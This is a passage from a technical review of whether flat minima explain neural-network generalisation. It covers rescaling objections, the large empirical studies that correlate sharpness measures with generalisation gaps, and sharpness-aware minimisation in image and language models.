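With q = 2, a layer whose two eigenvalues are both 100 has shares of ½ and ½ and a sharpness of −0.69. A layer with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 has shares of 0.99 and 0.01 and a sharpness of −0.02. By this measure, the first layer is flatter, even though it is at least 100 times steeper in every direction. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had earlier held that flatness alone is not enough for a short description and that a minimum should also be equally flat for each weight.

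Multiplying a whole layer by c divides all its eigenvalues by c², which leaves their shares unchanged. Zhang, Sun and Liu prove this invariance, but only for whole layers. ReLU networks also let us rescale one unit at a time, so the original objection still applies. For example, if two hidden units are each active on only one of two training examples and have outgoing weights of 1, the Hessian of the first layer has two equal nonzero eigenvalues and its Rényi sharpness is −0.69. Dividing the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 keeps every prediction the same, but one eigenvalue becomes 100 times the other and the sharpness rises to −0.02.

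They also derive two bounds on test loss that improve as Rényi sharpness falls. The proof of one bound splits the determinant of the Hessian into a part for the Hessian's overall size and a part for its unevenness, and includes the size part in a constant. This proof also assumes an isolated minimum, which large networks rarely have.

The stronger support is experimental. Zhang, Sun and Liu trained residual networks and a small vision transformer on image datasets, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. Rényi sharpness agreed better with the ranking of generalisation gaps than the Hessian trace, adaptive sharpness and several other measures. They plotted results for the order q that gave the highest correlation, which favours their measure, although they also searched over the radius for adaptive sharpness. Their rule for choosing q from the shape of the spectrum matched the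 best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

### Necessary or sufficient

Rescaling refutes the claim that only flat minima generalise, because any minimum that generalises well and has a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp one that computes the same function. It does not refute the claim that flat minima generalise, which would require an example of a flat minimum that generalises badly.

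Rescaling may not be able to make a bad function flat. In the example, the sharpness a² + b² is never below 2|ab|, so rescaling cannot reduce a function's sharpness below that value. Suppose this lower limit is 50 for a good function and 500 for a bad one. Rescaling can raise the good network's sharpness to 5,000, but it cannot bring the bad one's below 500, so a measured sharpness of 60 would still rule out the bad function. Low sharpness also guarantees a small slope in this model, because the slope |ab| is at most half the sharpness, but high sharpness does not imply a large slope. A defender of the flat-minima explanation can therefore say that flatness is sufficient for good generalisation without being necessary.

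Critics answer that if sharpness can change while the function stays the same, it cannot explain how the function behaves. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) takes the result as a challenge to the claim that flatness causes generalisation. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function Centric Perspective On Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that the complexity of the learned function governs the geometry of the solution. On this view, the floor in the example matters only because it reflects the slope, so the explanation should be based on the slope. Critics can also point to weight normalisation and similar reparameterisations, which flatten bad minima as easily as good ones.

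SGD works in one particular set of coordinates, so a natural reply is to measure sharpness there. This helps with the first link, from SGD to flat minima, because the path of SGD depends on the coordinates. It doesn't help with the second link, from flat minima to generalisation, because test error depends only on the function. The static account uses sharpness for both links, so it must also assume that, among the minima SGD actually reaches, sharpness in the usual coordinates goes along with some property of the function that matters for new data. The rescaling argument cannot settle whether that is true. The evidence on that question comes from comparing many trained networks.

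Dinh and colleagues conclude only that flatness needs a more careful definition, tied to a particular parametrisation. They accept that among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) more directly challenge the idea that flatness is enough for good generalisation. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, they found two-layer ReLU networks that are as flat as possible and still fail on new data.

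### Bennett's alternative

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), Bennett draws the strongest conclusion from rescaling, arguing that if anyone can create sharpness from nothing, "it cannot be the cause of anything". Bennett instead attributes generalisation to weakness, the number of completions compatible with what the network has learned.

A rule that fixes the answers to two of ten yes-or-no questions is compatible with 2⁸ = 256 ways of answering the rest, while a rule that fixes five is compatible with 2⁵ = 32. The first rule is weaker, so it is less likely to conflict with answers that turn up later. An earlier paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), defines a rule's weakness as the number of compatible ways of answering, and concludes that if all tasks are equally likely, no other criterion for choosing between rules needs fewer examples. The 2026 paper proves a related optimality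 result assuming that future demands are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information.

Weakness has an advantage over sharpness because it does not depend on how we write the weights. But a trained network gives a definite output for every input, so someone has to decide which completions to count. Bennett counts them in the learner's "embodied language". He criticises simplicity for depending on the encoding, but the choice of this language raises a similar worry.

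Bennett's first experiment varies the amount of data. On MNIST, an accuracy advantage that he attributes to large batches fell from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. He concludes that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder, not a cause. This doesn't follow, because every network's generalisation gap shrinks with enough data, which leaves any cause of differences between the gaps, including weakness, with less to explain. The pattern also fits a rival account in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which reports that sharp minima that generalise well exist but occupy little volume, so training rarely finds them, and that more data makes them relatively larger.

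Bennett's other experiment compares 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, the rank correlation with generalisation was +0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness, and simplicity did not predict generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, the correlation for weakness was +0.384. These correlations are modest, since 0.374 squared is 0.14. The negative correlation for sharpness means that sharper networks tended to generalise worse, as the flatness account predicts, though Bennett presents it as evidence against flatness. With 100 networks, a correlation of that size would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If weakness and sharpness are unrelated, their correlations with generalisation on MNIST differ in strength by only about one standard error.

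Weakness therefore did better than sharpness in the experiment, but by a margin that could be due to chance. Like the batch-size experiments, this one also shows only a correlation. A better test would vary sharpness and weakness separately. Varying sharpness is easy, because rescaling changes it without changing weakness. It is harder to train networks that differ in weakness but have the same sharpness under a measure that rescaling cannot change.

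## Sharpness measured across thousands of trained networks

Rescaling produces sharp copies of good networks, but ordinary training may never reach most of them, so sharpness could still separate good networks from bad ones among those it does reach. Researchers have tested this by training many networks with different settings and checking whether the flatter ones do better on new data. In the first large study, sharpness predicted performance on new data better than any other kind of measure. Most later studies found a weaker link, or one that held only among networks trained in similar ways.

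### Ranking 2,187 networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. For the main comparison, the researchers chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They defined the generalisation gap as test error minus training error. They stopped each run when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because with a fixed number of epochs some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in their gaps.

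Their statistic is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is calculated from every pair of networks. A pair is in the right order if the sharper network has the larger gap, and in the wrong order if it has the smaller gap. τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose four networks have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gaps of 5, 4, 7 and 9 points. Of the six pairs, only the two flattest networks are in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2.

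A measure can get a high τ by reflecting only one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflects only a network's depth, and is otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore added a granulated coefficient. To compute it, they vary one setting while holding the other six fixed, calculate τ within each group of three networks, and average first over the groups and then over the seven settings. The depth-only measure has a granulated coefficient of 0.11.

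The most successful sharpness measure lets each weight change by up to a given fraction of its size. The measure is the inverse of the largest fraction at which even the worst such change keeps the training error at or below 10%. It is close to the box sharpness that Keskar and colleagues used in 2016. The table compares it with other measures. The last row ranks networks by the setting itself, using the common belief about its effect (for instance, that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap).

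| Measure | Overall τ | Granulated | Batch size only | Learning rate only | Depth only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, moves in proportion to weights | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Average sharpness, moves in proportion to weights | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.896 | −0.215 |
| Worst-case sharpness combined with weight size | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.542 | 0.716 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
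| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| Bound based on the layers' largest singular values | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.262 | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| The setting itself | – | – | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.909 | 0.969 |

The best overall score, 0.484, means that about 26% of pairs were in the wrong order. To show how hard the task is, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps after adding random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. That ranking scored 0.714 overall and 0.487 on the granulated coefficient, so the sharpness measure did better on the granulated coefficient but worse overall.

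Several measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, even though they appear in proven bounds on it. Gradient variance, which is close to the quantity that Xu and colleagues propose as an alternative to flatness, correlated positively with the gap for all seven settings, though usually less strongly than the best sharpness measure.

All the networks were fairly small image classifiers, trained without data augmentation.

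### Why correlation across settings does not establish a cause

A correlation between sharpness and generalisation across learning rates is as ambiguous as one across batch sizes, because either change may improve generalisation in another way and lower sharpness only as a side effect.

Sharpness can correlate strongly with generalisation even if flatness has no effect on it. Suppose we train nine networks, three at each of three learning rates, and a higher learning rate improves generalisation for some unrelated reason. Each network's sharpness is close to 2/η, the limit that the learning rate η imposes. Of the 36 pairs of networks, sharpness correctly ranks all 27 that have different learning rates and does no better than chance on the other nine, so the expected τ is 27/36 = 0.75.

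Granulating doesn't solve this problem. Even if sharpness were only a side effect of the learning rate, it could perfectly rank networks that differ only in learning rate. Jiang and colleagues' table is consistent with such a side effect. When the learning rate varied, the best sharpness measure had a correlation of 0.762, while the learning rate itself had one of 0.733.

Jiang and colleagues tried to go further with a test of conditional independence. They measured how much information the direction of a change in sharpness gives about the direction of the change in the gap when up to two settings are known, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information). They took the lowest value over all choices of those settings. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054, higher than any other measure and about the same as the true gap with random errors of five percentage points added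 (0.050). But five or more settings could still vary in each comparison, and any of them could produce a correlation. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as only a small step towards identifying causes.

Adding a sharpness penalty to the training loss is not a clean test either, because SGD may already keep sharpness low and nobody can simply switch that effect off. If the penalty does not improve generalisation, the reason may be that it repeats what SGD already does.

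*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a measure that we would expect to correlate with test error but that does not cause it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights and x is the input. Training finds the shortest w for which y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training example, where y is the label, +1 or −1. A shorter w puts the boundary between the classes farther from the data, and test error has an upper bound proportional to the length of w divided by P, the number of training examples. We would therefore expect shorter weights to go with lower test error across many datasets. But if we multiply w by 10 after training, the bound becomes ten times larger while every prediction, and so the test error, stays the same. The length of w after training is a result of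 the data and the training rule, and changing it alone does not affect test error.

This is the rescaling argument applied to a model where the measure is useful in practice. A measure can predict test error over a range of ordinary training runs without influencing it, and the prediction can fail when we change the training in a new way. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore suggest judging a measure by how many kinds of change its predictions hold under.

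### The worst setting instead of the average one

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with different learning rates, widths, depths and amounts of training data. They compared configurations that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two or three. They trained ten networks from different random seeds per configuration, giving 100 pairs per comparison and 1.6 million pairs in total for the 24 measures. For each measure, they computed how often it predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation, giving more weight to large changes and discarding those small enough to be noise.

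Jiang and colleagues would average these error rates over all comparisons, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the highest one. Each of the 24 measures, including those based on sharpness, had at least one comparison in which its prediction was wrong for every pair of seeds.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the gap, but many were wrong in most comparisons of depth. A measure based on flatness and weight size predicted the change from three layers to four well, but failed completely on the change from four to five. Nearly all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. Width was hard to test because it changed the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after Dziugaite and colleagues removed the noise.

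This is a demanding standard, since one unusual setting among thousands can give a measure the worst possible score. Even a real cause could fail it if, for example, flatness helps but a fifth layer does greater harm in some other way. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that sharpness alone determines which network generalises better, but weaker evidence on whether sharpness contributes. However, an average such as 0.484 can hide whole groups of comparisons in which the prediction is consistently backwards.

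### Lower sharpness without better accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, looked for changes in training that affect sharpness and test accuracy separately. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and trained most of their networks on CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached 99%. Their main architecture was VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, without batch normalisation.

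With batches of 100, raising the learning rate η lowered the sharpness and improved test accuracy, as the flatness explanation predicts. With batches of 5,000, raising η also lowered the sharpness, which stayed close to 2/η, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. Excess sharpness does not explain this, because some small-batch networks were clearly more accurate than large-batch networks with about the same sharpness.

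They then held the temperature T, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, constant. For example, a learning rate of 0.005 with batches of 100 has the same temperature as 0.025 with batches of 500. Test accuracy was about the same at a given temperature, but the runs with the higher learning rate ended with lower sharpness. Jastrzębski and colleagues had found that both accuracy and sharpness follow this ratio, but in these experiments only accuracy did. This fits the curvature limits, because the ceiling of 2/η is set by the learning rate, not the temperature.

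Three other changes gave similar results:

- **Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)**, a method that trains networks to stay in flat regions, lowered the sharpness at both batch sizes. It raised test accuracy for small batches, but had no benefit for large ones and sometimes reduced accuracy slightly. With batch normalisation, it helped at both sizes.
- **Dropout** in a small network on Fashion-MNIST lowered the sharpness more the stronger it was. Accuracy improved up to a dropout probability of 0.2. With batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, a probability of 0.7 gave a flatter network than 0.1 did, but a less accurate one.
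- **Batch normalisation** had little effect on sharpness at most learning rates, but made networks more accurate at high learning rates and less accurate at low ones.

These results are stronger evidence than a correlation over a fixed grid of settings, because in several cases sharpness fell substantially without a corresponding change in accuracy. Lower sharpness could still help when nothing else changes, since dropout at 0.7 also makes the network harder to train. Kaur and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to other measures, such as the Hessian trace. The largest eigenvalue changes under rescaling, so a measure that does not might predict generalisation better.

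### Transformers, fine-tuning and shifted data

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so rescaling does not change it. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. Someone who accepts the rescaling objection to flatness can still defend the weak hypothesis.

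With cross-entropy loss, adaptive sharpness also depends on the size of the network's outputs. Once a network classifies every example correctly, larger outputs can make the loss flatter without changing any classification. In a linear model with one weight and two classes, the adaptive sharpness for a correct output of size f is f²p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the correct class. This is 0.20 for an output of 1, 0.17 for 5 and 0.005 for 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured sharpness both on the raw outputs and after dividing each image's outputs by their spread across the classes.

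Their main measure is the largest rise in loss on groups of 256 training examples when each weight moves by at most a small fraction of its size, 0.2% for the image networks. They applied it to three collections of networks that other researchers had trained.

| Networks | How they differ | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
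| 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, augmentation and others | Little use on ImageNet, negative on shifted images |
| 50 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |

The vision transformers' test errors varied widely, from 21.8% to 37.2%. When sharpness was measured on raw outputs, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues also added networks pretrained on a larger set of images. Some of these had much lower test error than the original networks but were no flatter.

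The CLIP networks show how the learning rate can reverse the correlation between flatness and generalisation. In training from scratch, a higher learning rate often improves both. It also made the CLIP networks flatter, but it changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger training set. This made the networks worse on the shifted test sets, which contain drawings, sketches and especially difficult photographs of ImageNet objects.

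The BERT copies differ only in their random seeds, so differences in training settings could not produce a correlation between sharpness and error. On one type of sentence pair from a test built to expose shallow reading, their error ranged from 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not help distinguish the good copies from the bad ones. If flatness had a strong effect of its own here, we would expect at least some correlation.

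A defender of flatness could point out that the ImageNet networks had not fitted all their training data, so the measure partly reflects the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 18-layer residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had clearly lower test error. But augmentation changed test error in ways that sharpness didn't reflect, so across all the residual networks the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with normalised outputs and −0.36 with raw ones. Transformers with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness, and their correlation on raw outputs was −0.68. They tried twelve definitions of sharpness and several radii and came to similar conclusions.

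Adaptive sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. According to the paper, batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay also control the amount of noise in SGD. A study that varies all of these may therefore mostly test the effect of noise on generalisation, even if it appears to test several influences.

They also explain why no single measure should work everywhere, using a linear model much like the one Pesme and colleagues studied, but with each coefficient a product of two weights, β = uv. If we scale the moves of each weight suitably, average sharpness becomes the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, and worst-case sharpness becomes the size of the largest one. For the coefficients (0, 1), both measures are 1. For (0.4, 0.8), the average measure is 1.2 and the worst-case measure is 0.8. The first solution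 is therefore flatter than the second by the average measure but sharper by the worst-case measure.

The more useful ranking depends on the data. A small sum is a good sign if the true rule uses few inputs, but a small maximum is a better sign if it uses all inputs about equally. The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs, an assumption that cannot hold exactly with fewer examples than coefficients. However, the two measures also gave different rankings in simulations with 200 coefficients, 90% of them zero in the true rule. The best-suited measure had a correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

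### Measures that move when test error does not

Small changes to the optimiser or learning rate often barely affect test error. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that a measure that explains generalisation should be about as stable, and that many measures are not. Most of their tests in the main text use the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the results and takes the square root. The path norm stays the same when layers are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged, and researchers regard it as one of the better measures based on weight size.

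They trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST with training sets from 100 images to the full 50,000. With SGD and momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser and the same learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was near 0.1 and fluctuated. When they cut Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it rose to between 100,000 and a million and then fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error was similar in all three cases.

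The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted its data. In the run with Adam at 0.01, it climbed from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after training accuracy reached 100%. In the SGD run, it slowly fell.

One of the sharpness measures in the 2019 study combines the size of the weights with the size of the random changes to them that the network tolerates. The choice of optimiser affected this measure much less. But its values were almost the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the network's test error was much higher on CIFAR-10.

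Zhang and Louis also prove that when a network's normalisation layers cancel the scale of its weights, ordinary training with weight decay has an exact counterpart with an exponentially growing learning rate and a weight decay that varies over time. The two runs compute the same function at every step, so their test error is the same, but the weights become far larger in the second. Any measure based on raw weight size therefore grows. Ordinary Hessian sharpness falls, as it does under weight normalisation, and adaptive sharpness doesn't change.

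A measure that is stable under a change of optimiser does not necessarily predict generalisation. The number of weights in a network is stable in this way, but Jiang and colleagues found that it correlated negatively with the generalisation gap. Zhang and Louis instead favour a bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training set. This bound followed the difficulty of the three datasets, but it does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot show whether SGD's noise helps.

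The main tests concern path norms and bounds, so they are indirect evidence about Hessian sharpness. The other studies provide the direct evidence and show the same pattern, in which a change in training either changes sharpness a lot and test error little, or moves them in opposite directions.

### Sharpness together with complexity

The most positive recent results come from Cheng and colleagues, who ask whether sharpness predicts generalisation when combined with a measure of the network's complexity. This follows from PAC-Bayes bounds, in which flatness guarantees nothing unless the complexity term is also small. The 2019 study had multiplied the two into one number and gained little. Cheng and colleagues suspected that this lost information, so they kept the two numbers separate.

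If one network is both flatter and simpler than another, it should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which the flatter, simpler network has the larger gap. Suppose network A has sharpness 1 and complexity 1, B has 2 and 3, and C has 3 and 2. A is flatter and simpler than both others, so the pairs A–B and A–C count. B is flatter than C but more complex, so there is no prediction for the pair B–C and it is left out. If A has a smaller gap than B but a larger gap than C, the contradiction rate is 50%.

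They tested twelve combinations of architecture, dataset and optimiser. For each one, they trained at least 48 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept the 24 to 58 networks whose training loss was at most 0.01. They measured sharpness by the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, adjusted for weight size, and by the rise in loss at a finite radius. Their largest radius, 0.50, moves each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of half the weight's size.

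The radius made a great difference. For an 18-layer residual network without batch normalisation, the Hessian trace combined with the size of the weights had a contradiction rate of 49.5%, no better than chance. The finite-radius version of the same trace had a rate of 3.4%. Whether the measure used the trace or the largest eigenvalue usually mattered much less.

The table gives the rates for seven of the combinations. All used SGD except the vision transformer, which used AdamW, a variant of Adam. For a single measure, the rate covers all pairs of networks, as with Kendall's τ. "Function norm" is the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average over the classes.

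| Networks | Hessian trace alone | Finite-radius trace alone | Function norm alone | Finite-radius trace with weight size | Finite-radius trace with function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| ResNet18, no normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
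| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet, no normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

The finite-radius trace did well on its own. For the normalised ResNet18, it put 13.3% of pairs in the wrong order, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.73, much better than in the earlier studies. This may be partly because the networks in each group differed only in their optimiser settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also found a strong correlation among residual networks with the same augmentation. The radius was much larger, too, than in their main measure, which moved each weight by at most 0.2% in the worst direction, though they also tried larger moves and random ones.

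The low error rates for combinations overstate the improvement because they exclude pairs on which the two measures disagree. For the ResNet18 without normalisation, the finite-radius trace alone is wrong for 19.1% of pairs and the function norm for 16.2%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong for 3.1% of pairs and both right for 67.8%. Excluding disagreements alone would then lower the error rate to 4.4%, but leave nearly 30% of pairs without a prediction. The actual rate is 1.5%, so the two measures do complement each other, but the drop from 19.1% to 1.5% exaggerates how much.

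Pooling networks with different architectures separated good complexity measures from bad ones. Cheng and colleagues combined the 152 networks of the four CIFAR-10 groups in the table. With the finite-radius trace as the sharpness measure, the function norm had a contradiction rate of 2.1%, compared with 29.9% for weight size, 36.8% for the path norm and 28.2% for the product of the layers' largest singular values. A measure based on weight size can thus rank networks of one design well but fail across designs. The function norm also had a lower contradiction rate than weight size when they pooled SGD and AdamW runs (6.6% against 27.0%) and when they pooled six groups from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (2.7% against 30.7%).

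In the pools, most of the success seems to come from the function norm rather than flatness. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the finite-radius trace with the ordinary one in the four-group pool, the rate with the function norm rose only from 2.1% to 4.1%. But for ResNet18 trained with AdamW, the same replacement raised the rate from 3.6% to 44.1%.

Some of the function norm's success may also come from Cheng and colleagues measuring the gap in loss, because the cross-entropy loss of a wrong answer grows with the size of the output. Suppose a two-class network gets 10% of test images wrong. Its test loss is about 0.51 if all its outputs have size 5, and about 1.0 if they all have size 10. The test error is the same, but the gap in loss doubles along with the function norm. Any success that comes from this effect would disappear if the gap were measured in test error.

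The WideResNet without normalisation remained unexplained. The best of the sixteen combinations of sharpness and complexity had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, only slightly better than the 29.1% for the function norm alone. For this network, the finite-radius trace was wrong for 46.3% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures of the same two quantities would help or whether a third factor is missing.

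## Algorithms that seek flat minima, and flat minima that fail on new data

The studies of trained networks measured sharpness after training. A more direct test of whether flatness causes good generalisation is to train networks with an algorithm that seeks flat minima. If it does, the algorithm should produce better networks, and the flattest solutions should do well on new data. The best-known algorithm that seeks flat minima does improve many image classifiers. But theorists have since found solutions that are as flat as possible and fail on almost every new input, and a case in which the algorithm succeeds for some reason other than flatness alone.

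### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss L(w) with the highest loss within a distance r of the current weights:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε) over all moves ε of length at most r

Finding the true maximum at every step would take too much computation, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) estimates it. Each step uses one batch and has four parts:

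1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Climb a distance r along the normalised gradient, to w′ = w + r g/‖g‖. If the loss rose in a straight line, this would be the highest point within reach.
3. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at w′.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the new gradient there: w ← w − ηg′.

A SAM step needs two gradients, so it costs about twice as much as an SGD step.

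The valley from the discussion of label noise, with loss ½h(s)x², shows why SAM moves to flatter places. Near the floor, where x is almost zero, the gradient points across the valley, so the climb moves x by r. At that higher point, the gradient also has a component ½h′(s)r² along the valley, which step 4 follows downhill towards smaller h. In effect, SAM descends ½h(s)r², the rise in loss at distance r. With r = 0.05, this is 0.125 where h = 100 and 0.00125 where h = 1. Label noise produces a similar drift by moving x away from the floor at random, whereas SAM moves x away by design. But if the gradient is exactly zero, the climb has no direction and SAM stays where it is.

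Foret and colleagues motivated the method with a bound showing that, with high probability, the test loss is at most the highest training loss within distance r of the weights w, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/r². As with the PAC-Bayes bounds, flatness does not guarantee a low test loss if the weights are too large.

### The gains on image classifiers

The table gives some of the test errors from 2020.

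| Network and training | Dataset | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| WideResNet, basic augmentation | CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet, basic augmentation | CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet, strong augmentation and an added regulariser | CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs | ImageNet | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-152, 400 epochs | ImageNet | 20.9% | 18.4% |

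On CIFAR, Foret and colleagues also ran SGD for twice as many epochs and reported the better of the two results, so SAM's extra computation does not explain its gains. The same holds on ImageNet, where ResNet-152 reached 18.5% error after 200 epochs with SAM and 20.9% after 400 epochs with SGD, which takes about as much computation. The gains were small where other regularisers were already strong, and much larger when some training labels were wrong, a setting where early stopping also matters.

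SAM found flatter minima. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. Test error fell as well. Because SAM is designed to lower sharpness, this is better evidence for the second link, from flatness to generalisation, than a correlation across learning rates. But SAM changes the whole course of training, and two details of the 2020 experiments suggest that the flatness of the training loss is not what improves generalisation.

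Foret and colleagues split each batch across eight processors, and each processor computed its own climb from its share of the examples. When they varied m, the number of examples per climb, smaller values tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured over small groups also predicted the generalisation gap better than sharpness measured over the whole training set, although the bound concerns the whole set.

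Chang and Khanna's comparison of shared features with memorisation suggests a possible reason. With 100 examples of curvature h each, the largest rise in average loss within distance r is ½hr² for the shared feature and ½hr²/100 for the memorising solution, which looks flatter. If SAM instead perturbs the weights separately for each example, the average rise is ½hr² for both, so SAM no longer favours memorisation.

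SAM also approximates its gradient. The exact gradient of its objective has an extra term, because the uphill step depends on the weights. Foret and colleagues left this term out to save computation, but when they included it in an initial experiment, performance got worse. If lower sharpness were all that mattered, we would expect the more exact gradient to do at least as well.

### Language models

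SAM has been less successful in language modelling. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained transformers on C4 web text. SAM typically had a higher validation loss than AdamW throughout training, even though each SAM step took twice as much computation.

They traced the problem to how SAM lowers sharpness. To first order, SAM adds r‖∇L‖ to the loss, and the gradient of this penalty has two parts. One part changes the network's outputs so that the loss is less sensitive to them. The other makes the outputs less sensitive to the weights. A network can achieve the first simply by becoming more confident, whether or not it is right, because larger outputs flatten the cross-entropy loss.

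In image transformers, the two parts of the penalty's gradient had similar sizes for most of training. In language models, the part that acts through the outputs made up nearly all of the gradient. Singh and colleagues therefore designed Functional-SAM, which removes that part. It reached a lower validation loss than AdamW and SAM in the same number of steps, including in models with about a billion weights, though it still needs two gradients per step. So lower sharpness can come with better or worse predictions, depending on what lowers it.

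Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a task with a smaller dataset, is a more favourable setting, because the model reuses limited data and can overfit. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined SAM with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a small correction to them. On eight language tasks with RoBERTa, a model with 355 million weights, the combination averaged 89.4, against 88.4 for LoRA alone and 88.9 for training all the weights. Two of the eight tasks account for over two thirds of the gain over LoRA. With GPT-2, scores for generated text rose by 0.5 points or less.

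The gains also depended on the radius r. Qwen-VL-Chat, which answers questions about images, scored 90.1% on a set of science questions with LoRA. With the new method, it scored 91.6% at r = 0.2 but 89.6% at r = 0.6. On a second set, the best radius was 0.05. Choosing the radius with the best final score on each task favours the new method. *EFlat-LoRA* reuses the previous climb instead of computing a new one, so on GPT-2 it took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as LoRA.

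*Flat-RLVR* (2026) extends SAM to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It reports that SAM reduces distribution sharpening, in which training mainly raises the probability of answers that were already likely.

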